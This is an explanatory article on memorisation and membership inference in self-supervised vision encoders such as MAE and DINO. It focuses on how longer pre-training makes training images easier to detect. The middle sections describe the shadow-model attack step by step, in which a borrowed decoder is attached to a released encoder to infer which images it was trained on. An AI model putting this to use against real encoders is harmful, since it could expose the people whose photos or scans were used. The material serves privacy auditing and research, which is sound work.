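# Memorisation and generalisation in self-supervised vision models: how longer pre-training separates training images from unseen ones

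## Self-supervised training, members and non-members, and how the gap is measured

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on unlabelled images. The network learns by solving a task whose answer is already in the image, such as filling in a hidden part. The result is an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called the image's representation. Engineers can use the representation to classify photographs, outline objects or estimate depth. Researchers call the label-free stage pre-training. It usually runs over the same images many times, and each full pass is called an epoch.

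An image in an encoder's pre-training collection is a member, and any other image is a non-member. An encoder that had learned only general facts about images would process both alike. Real encoders often process them slightly differently, and someone with access to the encoder may be able to use the difference to infer which images it was trained on. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *EncoderMI*, give two reasons to try this. A photographer may suspect that a company trained on her pictures without permission, and a hospital that shares an encoder may expose the patients whose scans it was trained on. Experiments can test whether the difference grows with more epochs, but the result depends partly on how the encoder was trained and partly on how the experimenter measures the difference.

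### Learning without labels

Joint-embedding methods train an encoder to give similar outputs for different versions of one photograph. SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, is the plainest example. For every image in a batch of N, the procedure makes two augmented views by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The encoder turns each view into a representation, and a small second network, the projector, maps the representation to a shorter list of numbers, z. For two views i and j of the same image the loss is

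$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where sim is cosine similarity, the sum runs over the other 2N − 1 views in the batch, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The loss falls when the two views of one image move together and when views of other images move away. With a batch of 8,192 images, each view has 16,382 views of other images to stand apart from. After training, engineers throw the projector away and keep the encoder, which papers also call the backbone.

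This loss allows an encoder to match two views by an incidental feature of the photograph. Chen and colleagues noticed that crops of one image tend to share a colour distribution, so a colour histogram alone could tell images apart. They distorted the colours to stop the encoder from relying on this cue.

Later methods still match views of an image, but in different ways. MoCo stores outputs from earlier batches in a queue, so it can compare each image with many others without a huge batch. DINO, introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), drops the comparison with other images. It trains a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher" whose weights are a running average of the student's. The teacher receives only large crops of an image, while the student also receives small ones. The two networks could collapse,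 satisfying the task trivially by giving every image the same output. DINO avoids this by subtracting a running mean from the teacher's output and sharpening the result. VICReg, described in *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023), prevents collapse more directly. It minimises the squared distance between the outputs for two views, with one added term that keeps each output number varying across the batch and another that reduces the correlation between the numbers.

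Masked image modelling uses a single version of each image. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the masked autoencoder, or MAE, which divides an image into a grid of patches, typically 196, and hides 75% of them at random. The encoder processes only the remaining 49. A small decoder then predicts the missing pixels from the encoded patches and placeholders for the hidden ones. The loss is the mean squared error on the hidden patches alone. Each image gets a new random mask every epoch, so the model has to predict a different set of patches. After pre-training, engineers discard the decoder and feed the encoder whole images.

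The usual test of either kind of encoder is a linear probe. The experimenter freezes the encoder, computes representations for a set of labelled images, trains a linear classifier on them and records its accuracy on held-out images. The probe only partly measures downstream accuracy, which is accuracy on the tasks people want the encoder for. Kaiming He and colleagues got 73.5% from a linear probe of a large MAE on ImageNet, the standard collection of about 1.3 million photographs, and 81.0% when they also retrained just the last block of the encoder.

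Self-supervised pre-training takes many epochs. Chen and colleagues trained SimCLR for up to 1,000 epochs, but trained their supervised comparison models for 90 and found no benefit from training them longer. Bardes and colleagues (2021) also trained VICReg for 1,000 epochs. *Stare at What You See* (2022) lists 300 epochs for MoCo v3, 400 for DINO and 1,600 for MAE. Kaiming He and colleagues found that MAE's linear-probe accuracy was still rising at 1,600 epochs.

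The amount of image data in an epoch differs across methods. An MAE encoder receives a quarter of each image per epoch, while a method with two views receives roughly two images' worth. For each photograph, 1,600 epochs of MAE therefore provide about 400 full images' worth of patches, and 300 epochs of MoCo provide about 600. Shorter runs are also common now. In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) trained most of their MAE models for about 160 epochs and DINOv3, a successor to DINO, for about 200. They used 1,600 epochs only for an extended MAE run.

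Repetition can vary even within one training run. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni and colleagues (2025) trained their largest model for a million steps of 4,096 images each. A tenth of the steps used ImageNet alone, and the rest drew mostly on 1.689 billion images from Instagram. Dividing the number of images processed by the size of each dataset gives about 320 passes over each ImageNet image and at most about two over each Instagram image.

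### Overfitting, memorisation and leakage

Writers on this subject often treat overfitting, memorisation and leakage as the same thing. A model overfits when it does worse, on average, on unseen images than on its training images. Memorisation is the effect that including a particular image in training has on the model's behaviour on that image. Researchers measure it for each image with the leave-one-out score, which compares how the model behaves on the image with how a model trained in the same way but without it behaves. Leakage occurs when someone with access to the model can detect that an image was in the training set.

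Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, define overfitting as the expected loss on fresh data minus the expected loss on training data. They use an earlier result that this difference equals the average change in loss on a training example when a fresh example replaces it in training. A real gap between the averages therefore implies some memorisation, but a small gap is weak evidence about any single image. If training on an image moved the model's score for it by 0.5 for 16 of 20,000 images and had no effect for the rest, the average gap would be 0.0004, which no ordinary test would detect.

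Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*, trained classifiers of handwritten digits that showed no overfitting. They searched for unusual images, trained further models without each one, and checked whether the target model's output for that image was unusual compared with theirs. Out of 20,000 images, they found 16 whose presence in the training data they could infer with over 90% precision in 74% of the models. Regularisation, the standard remedy for overfitting, did not reliably prevent this. One image remained identifiable, with 100% precision, in 34% of the models.

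Self-supervised encoders show a similar split. Meehan, Bordes and colleagues found in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (2023) that, with more epochs, the gap between a linear probe's accuracy on training and test images shrank while their measure of memorisation rose. Judged by the probe gap alone, the encoder would have seemed to memorise less as training continued.

Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) note in *SoK*, a survey of work on memorisation, that people add to the confusion by also using "overfitting" for the stage at which performance on unseen data starts to get worse after having improved. Memorisation can begin well before that stage. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a language model's loss on a text can drop below what it would have been without that text in training, at a time when further training would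 still improve a model that had never seen the text.

A failed attack is weak evidence that an encoder has memorised nothing, because the attack may rely on the wrong signal. Liu, Qu and colleagues applied attacks designed for classifiers to encoders and got results close to guessing. When they instead compared the encoder's outputs for several augmented views of an image, they correctly classified 88.7% to 96.5% of images as members or non-members on Tiny-ImageNet, a small collection of photographs, depending on how much they assumed the attacker knew.

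Yeom and colleagues built an extreme, artificial case which shows that a model can leak membership without overfitting. Their training algorithm adds extra examples, derived from the real ones with a secret key. A partner who holds the key can then tell almost perfectly which examples were in the training set, while the model's ordinary accuracy hardly changes.

Overfitting still matters. Most attacks on the classifiers tested in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) grew more accurate as the gap between training and test accuracy widened. A large gap is a useful warning that attacks may succeed, but a small gap is much weaker evidence that they will fail.

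### Scores, gaps and attacks

To compare members with non-members, an experimenter needs a number for each image. For an MAE the obvious choice is the reconstruction error on hidden patches, and for a joint-embedding encoder it is the similarity between the outputs for two views. The member gap is the difference between the mean score of the members and the mean score of comparable non-members. For an error, where lower is better, it is convenient to write

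$$\text{member gap} = \text{mean error on non-members} - \text{mean error on members}$$

so that a positive gap means the model does better on the images it trained on. When the score is the training loss, this is an estimate of overfitting as Yeom and colleagues define it.

A gap between training and unseen images is hard to interpret without knowing which score was used. *From Linearity to Non-Linearity* (2025) reports that masked autoencoders with more layers reconstructed images with less error, but their linear-probe accuracy was not always higher. A gap in reconstruction error may likewise not appear in classification. How well a gap separates the two groups also depends on how much scores vary within each group. A gap of 0.05 would separate them almost perfectly if errors within each group varied by 0.01, but would be nearly useless if they varied by 0.5.

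For this reason researchers also measure how well an attacker could use the score for membership inference, which means trying to decide from a model's behaviour whether a given image was in its training set. The invented example below gives reconstruction errors for ten members and ten non-members.

| Group | Reconstruction errors, lowest first | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 0.21, 0.24, 0.26, 0.28, 0.30, 0.33, 0.35, 0.38, 0.41, 0.44 | 0.32 |
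| Non-members | 0.19, 0.27, 0.31, 0.34, 0.36, 0.39, 0.42, 0.45, 0.47, 0.50 | 0.37 |

The member gap is 0.05. Suppose the attacker labels every image with an error of 0.35 or less a member. She correctly labels seven of the ten members, so her true-positive rate (TPR) is 70%. She also labels four of the ten non-members as members, so her false-positive rate (FPR) is 40%. Her attack success rate is the share of all twenty images that she classifies correctly. She gets seven members and six non-members right, which is 65%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

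Membership advantage is TPR minus FPR. When the two groups are equally large, it carries the same information as the success rate, which is then the average of TPR and 1 − FPR. Doubling the success rate and subtracting 1 gives the membership advantage, which in the example is 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.30.

Yeom and colleagues consider an attacker who calls an image a non-member with probability equal to its loss divided by the largest possible loss, B. This attacker's advantage is exactly the expected member gap divided by B. If errors in the example can range from 0 to 1, the advantage would be 0.05, compared with 0.30 for the attacker who uses the cut-off. A gap in a bounded loss therefore guarantees some leakage, though a better attack may extract much more.

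Success rate and advantage depend on the cut-off, but the AUC (area under the curve) does not. The AUC is the probability that a random member looks more like a member than a random non-member does, and 50% again means guessing. In the example, the member has the lower error in 68 of the 100 possible pairs of one member and one non-member, so the AUC is 68%.

The attacker in the example cannot identify any member with confidence, even though these figures look moderately alarming. The lowest error, 0.19, belongs to a non-member, so any cut-off low enough to avoid false positives also misses every member. If that one error were 0.29 and the other nineteen were unchanged, the success rate at the old cut-off would stay at 65% and the AUC would rise only to 72%, but she could identify three of the ten members with no false positives.

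Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, found the same weakness in a real attack. They trained a classifier on half of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and it reached 92% accuracy on test images. An attack that labels low-loss images as members had a success rate of 60%. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where its predictions should be most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. The attack was far better at identifying non-members, as the 1% of images with the highest loss were all non-members.

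"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" compares two hypothetical attacks. The first is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random for everyone else. The second is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. Both have the same average success rate, but only the first harms particular people.

Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a low, fixed FPR. TPR at 1% FPR is the share of members that the attacker correctly identifies when she mislabels only 1% of non-members as members. Random guessing would identify 1% of members. The example above has only ten non-members, so its FPR moves in steps of 10% and is too coarse for this measure. Even with 1,000 non-members, the estimate depends on only ten false positives. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025), a survey, recommends reporting TPR at 0.1% and 1% FPR alongside the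 AUC when the test set is large enough.

### What a fair comparison needs

Members and non-members must come from the same distribution. Suppose an MAE was trained on holiday snapshots and tested with product photographs on white backgrounds as non-members. The non-members might well score better than the members, whatever the encoder had memorised, because white backgrounds are easy to reconstruct. If the product photographs were the members and the snapshots the non-members, the experimenter would report a large member gap that training had not caused. This is a practical worry for encoders such as CLIP, which are trained on vast web collections, because nobody outside the company that trained the encoder can draw a matching set at random.

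Yeom and colleagues build the condition into their formal definition. A challenger draws a training set, trains a model, and tosses a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a random training example or a fresh draw from the same source. Without the model, the example is equally likely to be either, so any advantage the attacker has over guessing must come from the model. The simplest way to meet the condition in an experiment is to split one dataset at random before training, as Carlini and colleagues did with CIFAR-10, using 25,000 images for training and 25,000 as non-members.

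The comparison also has to show what would have happened if the image had been left out of training. A random held-out set is enough for measuring averages, since easy and hard images appear in both groups at about the same rate. It is not enough for judging a single image, because reconstruction error also depends on how difficult the image is. Almost any MAE has a low error on a photograph of clear sky and a high error on one of a crowded street. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) attributes the failure of many attacks to the lack of a correction for difficulty, without which they cannot tell an easy non-member from a hard member.

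A reference model, trained in the same way but without the image being tested, corrects for how easy the image is. If the non-member with an error of 0.19 in the table also gets 0.19 from a reference model, the image is merely easy. If the member with an error of 0.44 gets 0.60 from a reference model, the encoder has probably memorised something about it, although a plain cut-off would have classed it as a non-member. One reference model leaves some doubt, because two training runs also differ by chance.

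To account for chance, Carlini and colleagues use many shadow models, which an attacker trains on known data to learn how members and non-members differ. They train some with the image being tested and some without it, and fit a bell curve to the image's losses in each group. They then check which curve better fits the target model's loss on that image. In one demonstration on CIFAR-10, they trained 1,024 models.

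Training many reference models is rarely practical for self-supervised encoders. He et al. needed 31 hours on 128 specialised processor cores to train one large MAE for 1,600 epochs, and 1,024 such runs would occupy the same hardware for more than three and a half years. Meehan et al. used only two encoders, trained on separate random parts of ImageNet, with each serving as the reference for the other.

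## Masked image models trained for 100 to 500 epochs

Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attack Against Masked Image Modeling*, tested whether longer pre-training makes training images easier to detect. They trained masked autoencoders on small photographs for between 100 and 500 epochs, then attacked the encoders to tell training images from unseen ones. On CIFAR-10, the attack did little better than guessing after 100 epochs, but classified almost 73% of images correctly after 500. Li and colleagues conclude that extra epochs make a model "over-memorize" its training images. Their results show that these images become easier to detect, but don't establish that the added memorisation harms the encoder.

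### Reconstructing an image to test membership

To test whether an image was in the training set, the attacker repeats the encoder's training task on it. She hides most of the image, reconstructs the hidden part and measures the error. Pre-training reduced this error on the training images (members), so Li and colleagues expected members to have lower errors than non-members. They checked 1,000 images from each group and found that members' errors were clearly lower.

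The attacker usually has only the encoder, because its owner keeps or discards the decoder, and she cannot reconstruct images without a decoder. She also needs to know how low the reconstruction error must be to suggest that an image was in the training set. She solves both problems by training a shadow model.

She takes a set of her own images that resemble the encoder's training data and splits it into two parts. She trains a complete masked autoencoder, the shadow model, on one part and measures its reconstruction errors on both. Because she knows which images the shadow model was trained on, she can choose the error cut-off that best separates them from the rest. She then attaches the shadow model's decoder to the target encoder and trains only the decoder a little further on her own images, so that the two work together. Finally, she masks the image in question, reconstructs it with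 the combined network and classifies it as a member of the target encoder's training set if the error falls below the cut-off. For ViT-Base, the smallest encoder in the study, the cut-off was 0.0022 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0088 on TinyImageNet.

The borrowed decoder was trained only on the attacker's images, so it cannot have memorised the target's members unless the two collections overlap. Any difference the attack finds must therefore come from the encoder, which is the part that companies release.

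The attack assumes that the attacker has a copy of the encoder, whereas many companies offer only a service that returns representations. Li and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that customers get better results when they retrain the whole encoder for their own task, which requires a copy. The attacker is also assumed to know the mask ratio (the share of each image hidden in training) and to have images from the same distribution as the training set.

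Relaxing these assumptions weakened the attack by varying amounts. The target's decoder had eight layers. When the attacker used a different number, from four to twelve, success against ViT-Base on CIFAR-10 was between 69% and 71%, compared with 73% when she used eight. Against ViT-Huge, the largest encoder, success fell from 89% to 76% when she used ten. The attack also worked best when her mask ratio and images matched the target's, although encoders trained on CIFAR-10 remained vulnerable whichever of the three datasets she used for her shadow model.

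Older attacks mostly failed on the same encoders. Li and colleagues adapted EncoderMI, the attack on contrastive encoders, by passing each image through the encoder under ten random masks and measuring how similar the ten outputs were. Its success rate never exceeded 51.5%. In *A Unified and Scalable Membership Inference Method for Visual Self-supervised Encoder*, Zhu, Zha and colleagues (2025) also found that EncoderMI fails on masked image models. A classifier that uses the encoder's output and internal features did much better. Against ViT-Huge on TinyImageNet it reached 82.6%, close to the reconstruction attack's 83.4%, so both the encoder's features and its reconstruction errors contain evidence of membership.

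### Success rates after 100 to 500 epochs

For the epoch experiment, Li and colleagues used ViT-Base, which has 86 million parameters, and hid 75% of each image. CIFAR-100 is a dataset similar to CIFAR-10, but with 100 object categories instead of ten. The table gives the attack success rate.

| Dataset | 100 epochs | 200 epochs | 300 epochs | 400 epochs | 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5205 | 0.5620 | 0.6311 | 0.6756 | 0.7272 |
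| CIFAR-100 | 0.5285 | 0.5650 | 0.6036 | 0.6516 | 0.6931 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.5510 | 0.5970 | 0.6431 | 0.6831 | 0.6903 |

On CIFAR-10, these figures correspond to a membership advantage of about 0.04 after 100 epochs and 0.45 after 500. The conversion assumes equal numbers of members and non-members, which seems safe because the attacks that detected no signal scored almost exactly 50%.

The increases of 14 to 21 percentage points between 100 and 500 epochs are much larger than the measurement noise. Li and colleagues report the result for ViT-Base after 500 epochs in three separate tables, and the TinyImageNet values are 0.6806, 0.6903 and 0.6905, so differences of about one point mean little. The gain on TinyImageNet over the last 100 epochs is too small to distinguish from this noise, and the attack may have been levelling off there. On CIFAR-10, the attack was still improving by about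 five points per 100 epochs when the experiment stopped. Extending either trend to the 1,600 epochs that Kaiming He and colleagues used on ImageNet would be rash.

Li and colleagues do not say whether they trained a separate model for each number of epochs or saved one model at five points during a single run. MAE training normally lowers the learning rate towards zero by the end of a run, so a model saved partway through has converged less fully than one from a completed shorter run. If the figures come from a single run, part of the rise could be due to the falling learning rate rather than the extra epochs.

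They also report only the success rate at one cut-off, without AUC or TPR at a low FPR, so it is unclear whether the attacker could identify any member with confidence. A single cut-off on reconstruction error may well share the weakness that Carlini and colleagues found in the loss-based attack.

### Encoder size, regularisation and mask ratio

Larger encoders leaked more. The table below gives success rates on CIFAR-10 after 500 epochs, with and without two standard remedies for overfitting. L2 regularisation penalises large weights, and dropout switches off random parts of the network during training.

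| Encoder | Parameters | No remedy | L2 | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 86 million | 0.7267 | 0.7127 | 0.6432 |
| ViT-Large | 307 million | 0.8200 | 0.8130 | 0.7287 |
| ViT-Huge | 632 million | 0.8868 | 0.8820 | 0.7558 |

The ViT-Huge encoder has more than three parameters for each of the roughly 184 million colour values in CIFAR-10's 60,000 images. Li and colleagues attribute the effect of size to this surplus capacity. Success also rose from 70% to 83% on CIFAR-100 and from 68% to 83% on TinyImageNet.

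L2 regularisation lowered success by 1.4 points at most, which is close to the noise. Dropout lowered it by 8 to 13 points, but ViT-Huge with dropout still leaked more than ViT-Base without it. It is also unclear whether dropout is better than training for less time. ViT-Base scored 0.6432 after 500 epochs with dropout, a level it passed between 300 and 400 epochs without dropout. Li and colleagues did not measure the encoders' accuracy on later tasks, so their results do not show which approach leaves the more useful encoder.

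The results for mask ratio are harder to read.

| Share of image hidden | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5230 | 0.5300 | 0.7432 |
| 25% | 0.5290 | 0.5440 | 0.7227 |
| 50% | 0.6146 | 0.5940 | 0.7110 |
| 75% | 0.7267 | 0.6936 | 0.6905 |
| 90% | 0.7637 | 0.7588 | 0.7207 |

On both CIFAR datasets, hiding more of the image made training images much easier to detect. On TinyImageNet, the attack did best when training hid only 10% of the image, got steadily worse up to 75%, and improved somewhat at higher ratios. Li and colleagues describe the TinyImageNet results as relatively stable. They conclude that leakage generally rises with the mask ratio and suggest reconsidering high ratios for that reason. Their TinyImageNet results do not support that advice, since the usual ratio of 75% leaked least.

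Image size may explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues enlarged every image to 224 by 224 pixels. CIFAR images start at 32 by 32, so with the usual grid of 14 by 14 patches, each patch covers only about two original pixels in each direction. When just 10% of the patches are missing, an encoder can fill them in well from their neighbours, whether or not it has trained on the image. A patch of a TinyImageNet image covers between four and five original pixels in each direction, so filling it in depends more on memorisation. This is a guess, and the experiment cannot settle it, because the attacker always hid the same share of each image as was hidden in training. Hiding more therefore changed both what the encoder learned and how hard the membership test was.

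### What "over-memorize" would require

Li and colleagues explain the epoch results by saying that longer training makes models "over-memorize the pre-training set", which widens the gap between members and non-members. The measurements support part of this explanation, that the encoders memorised something. The members and non-members came from the training and test portions of the same datasets, so they should be about equally hard to reconstruct. The result that Yeom and colleagues used then implies that, if the average errors really differ, training on an image lowered its error, at least on average.

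Li and colleagues did not train reference models with individual images left out, so their results do not show how much the models memorised about any particular image. An image may fall below the cut-off simply because it is easy to reconstruct. The results also do not show whether the extra epochs affected most images slightly or a minority of them strongly.

The gap in error between members and non-members can widen without making the model worse, although the word "over-memorize" also implies that it was trained for too long. For example, if both groups start with an average error of 0.004 and further training lowers it to 0.001 for members and 0.002 for non-members, members become easier to detect, but the model also gets better at reconstructing images outside its training set. Further training is harmful if the error on non-members rises. Li and colleagues plot the training loss by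 epoch, which falls quickly, but they don't plot the same curve for non-members or measure downstream accuracy, so their results fit both cases.

The average error on non-members would have been especially informative. In *On Data Scaling in Masked Image Modeling*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained masked image models of five sizes on between 128,000 and 14 million images, then retrained them for classification, object detection and segmentation. Models with lower error on unseen images did better on all these tasks, with correlations between −0.54 and −0.91. Error on the training images was a much worse guide, because lower training error went with better results among models that had not overfitted but with worse results among those that had.

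Part of a reconstruction gap may also come from memorisation in the decoder, which does little damage. When Xie, Zhang and colleagues gave one encoder a larger decoder, the error fell from 0.46 to 0.41 on training images and rose from 0.47 to 0.50 on unseen images. Accuracy on ImageNet after retraining barely changed, from 84.4% to 84.5%. They suspect that the decoder protects the encoder from overfitting. The attack by Li and colleagues avoids counting this kind of memorisation because it uses a substitute decoder, but the larger decoder's results are another reason not to read a reconstruction gap as a loss of usefulness.

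### More repetition or simply more training

Going from 100 to 500 epochs on the same images also multiplies the number of optimisation steps by five. In 100 epochs over at most 60,000 images, an encoder processes no more than 6 million images, while the longest run by Kaiming He and colleagues processed about 2 billion. After only 100 epochs, ViT-Base may have reconstructed all images badly, leaving little difference between members and non-members to detect. The later rise could then come partly from the encoder learning to reconstruct images at all.

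Xie, Zhang and colleagues ran a cleaner test, in which they fixed the number of training steps and varied how often each image came up. However, they measured the model's usefulness on other tasks and its average error, not whether one can tell if an image was in the training set. Every run used batches of 2,048 images, so the number of passes over a dataset depends only on its size. The table gives results for an encoder with 195 million parameters on ADE20K, a task in which the model labels every pixel of a scene. The score is the average overlap between the predicted and true regions, in per cent.

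| Steps | Passes over 10% of ImageNet | Score | Passes over all of ImageNet | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125,000 | 2,000 | 43.4 | 200 | 48.0 |
| 250,000 | 4,000 | 43.1 | 400 | 50.2 |
| 500,000 | 8,000 | 41.9 | 800 | 51.1 |

Training for more steps improved the encoder when it used all of ImageNet but made it worse when it used a tenth of the images. After 500,000 steps on the smaller set, its error was 0.35 on training images and 0.52 on unseen ones. Extra steps alone therefore do not cause overfitting, which supports the view that repeated training on the same few images does. The experiment cannot separate the effect of more passes from that of fewer images, because with steps and batch size fixed, cutting the dataset to a tenth always means ten times as many passes.

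Xie, Zhang and colleagues also give an example that looks very much like memorisation. They masked a photograph of a dog so that the visible patches showed only white fur. The encoder trained on a tenth of ImageNet correctly filled in black hair, while the one trained on all of ImageNet filled in white. Both training sets included the photograph, so the example compares heavy with light repetition and does not show what a model trained without it would have filled in. Still, it is hard to see how the first encoder could have inferred black hair from white patches.

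These figures make it less clear that 500 epochs is too many. The decline in the table begins after 2,000 passes, and the same encoder was still improving after about 1,600 passes over half of ImageNet. The encoders that Li and colleagues attacked may have been improving too, but their datasets had less than a tenth as many images as half of ImageNet, and a decline might begin much sooner with so few.

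MAE draws a new mask on each pass, so repeated passes over an image are not identical. Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, compared fresh masks with a single mask per image reused throughout training. Without random cropping and flipping, fresh masks gave better downstream accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Restoring cropping and flipping narrowed the difference on the ImageNet subset, because they also change which part of the picture a mask hides. The 500 epochs in the membership experiment therefore gave the encoder many different reconstruction problems from each photograph, and members still became easier to detect.

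### Membership in models trained on more images

Li and colleagues avoided ImageNet because of the cost of training on it. ImageNet has more than twenty times as many images as CIFAR-10, and other work suggests that memorisation weakens as datasets grow. *A Minimal Masked Diffusion Language Model as an Associative Memory* (2026) describes a masked model that generates images, trained on ever smaller subsets of CIFAR-10. When trained on small subsets, the model could rebuild a training image with 95% of its tokens hidden. As the subsets shrank, a larger share of the images it generated were near copies of training images.

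Medical recordings show a similar pattern. In *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026) attacked encoders of heart recordings, including masked autoencoders. Leakage was greatest for small groups of patients or patients from a single institution, and larger, more varied datasets reduced it considerably. Because the non-members came from different datasets, they acknowledge that the attack may partly have detected differences in equipment or processing.

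Masked models trained on ImageNet still show a member gap, at least when the tester can pool many images. *Dataset Ownership Verification for Pre-trained Masked Models* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for a dataset owner who suspects that somebody has trained on her data. The owner needs only the representations the model returns. She trains a small decoder on 20,000 of her images to predict the representations of hidden patches. She then compares the decoder's errors on her remaining images with its errors on images the model cannot have seen, drawing 1,024 from each group and repeating this 30 times.

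The test gave the right answer for all 14 encoders that Xie, Song and colleagues examined, which covered ten masked training methods. For a ViT-Base MAE, the p-value on ImageNet was about 0.00001, meaning that a difference this large would rarely arise by chance. As a control, they ran the test on three datasets that the encoders had not trained on, and it gave no false positives. This partly supplies the comparison missing from the epoch experiment, though the control used different images instead of testing ImageNet images on an encoder that had never seen them. If the two groups of images in the control had been equally hard, the p-values would have spread evenly between 0 and 1, but 40 of the 42 were above 0.9. The images treated as unseen were evidently a little easier in those datasets, which makes false positives less likely.

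A test on a whole dataset can detect a gap too small to show whether an individual image was in the training set. With about 30,000 images drawn from each group, a difference of one-fiftieth of the spread between images would usually give a p-value below 0.05. If the errors followed a bell curve, using the same gap to classify single images would give an AUC of about 50.6%. The ImageNet results therefore confirm that masked models behave differently on training images at this scale, but they do not imply success rates like the 73% on CIFAR-10.

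Xie, Song and colleagues checked whether someone could hide the use of a dataset by ending training when the model stopped improving, though they did not compare different numbers of epochs. With early stopping on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the p-value of their detection test stayed at about 0.00001 for a ViT-Base MAE and rose only to 0.0001 for ViT-Large. The test also still detected the dataset when they added a loss term that penalised any difference in reconstruction error between seen and unseen images.

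## Why late training can fit individual images

The masked autoencoders that Li and colleagues attacked had processed every training image by the end of the first epoch, yet after 100 epochs training images were still hard to tell from unseen ones. This delay may be because gradient descent, the standard training procedure, fits patterns that many images share quickly but the details of a single image slowly. Those details may only begin to matter after hundreds of epochs.

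### Shared patterns before individual details

For each image in a batch, gradient descent computes how to change the network's weights to lower the loss on that image. It then averages these changes and moves the weights a small distance in the resulting direction. A change that helps the network reconstruct the sky in one photograph also helps with thousands of others, so it contributes strongly to the average. A change that helps only with a torn poster in the background of one photograph contributes very little, but it recurs in every epoch until the network has fitted the poster.

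Least-squares regression, which fits a weighted sum of features to a set of targets, makes this precise. Its loss is shaped like a bowl that is steep in some directions and shallow in others. The steepness in a direction is an eigenvalue, λ, and it is large when a feature is strong and common in the training data. With a learning rate of η, each step removes a share ηλ of the remaining distance to the best fit. After t steps, the share of the distance covered is

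$$1-(1-\eta\lambda)^t$$

With η = 0.1, a direction with λ = 1 is almost completely fitted after 100 steps. A direction with λ = 0.01 is only 9.5% fitted by then, and 39% fitted after 500 steps.

Both eigenvalues arise in an invented set of 100 images. Each image has one feature that all the images share and one feature of its own, both of strength 1. For each image, the model must predict a common value plus a random deviation with a variance of 1. The shared feature gives an eigenvalue of about 1. The individual features give eigenvalues of 0.01, because each occurs in only one of the 100 images. The table shows the results if every step uses all 100 images.

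| Steps | Shared feature fitted | Individual features fitted | Mean squared error, members | Mean squared error, non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | over 99.99% | 9.5% | 0.81 | 1.01 |
| 500 | about 100% | 39% | 0.36 | 1.01 |
| 1,600 | about 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 1.01 |

In this case, longer training increases the member gap from 0.20 to 0.97, making members easier to identify, but the model never gets worse on non-members. A new image has an individual feature that did not occur in training, so the model gives that feature no weight and predicts the common value.

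Harm becomes possible when a weak feature also occurs in unseen images. The model then has something real to learn from it, but a small training set gives a poor estimate of how much weight the feature deserves. If b is the correct weight, σ² the variance of the random deviations, n the number of training images and s the share fitted so far, the expected extra error on non-members is

$$\lambda b^2(1-s)^2 + \frac{s^2\sigma^2}{n}$$

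The first term is the part of the real pattern that the model has not yet learned, and it shrinks during training. The second comes from fitting coincidences in the sample, and it grows. With λ = 0.01, b = 1, σ² = 1 and n = 100, the extra error starts at 0.01, falls to 0.005 when the direction is half fitted, and climbs back to 0.01 when it is fully fitted. At a learning rate of 0.1, the extra error is lowest after about 690 steps. The error on members falls throughout, so the gap widens both while the error on non-members is falling and after it starts to rise. With 1,000 images, the extra error is lowest after about 2,400 steps, because coincidences matter less in a larger sample.

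Real encoders are not linear, and their features change during training, so these step counts do not apply to them.

### Fresh views, more images and larger models

Random crops and masks weaken the training signal from an individual detail because many views leave it out. If each single-image feature in the invented set appears in only a quarter of its image's views, its eigenvalue falls from 0.01 to 0.0025. The model then fits about 12% of the feature after 500 steps instead of 39%, and needs 2,000 steps to reach 39%. Random cropping and masking therefore delay the fitting of individual images, but cannot prevent it while the detail keeps reappearing.

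Augmentation may help encoders mainly by acting as extra data. Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024) tested this with DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, in *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*. Normally each view of an image gets its own random colour changes, which teaches the encoder to ignore colour. In one version of the experiment, all views of an image shared the same colour changes, so the encoder still received varied images but was under less pressure to ignore the variation. This encoder still scored well above 80% on ImageNet with a linear probe for each of three training datasets, though somewhat below the normal version. Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that enlarging the dataset matters more than teaching the encoder what to ignore. They also describe cropping and masking as very similar, since cropping removes the outside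 of an image and masking removes parts of the inside. They did not test whether either makes training images harder to tell from unseen ones.

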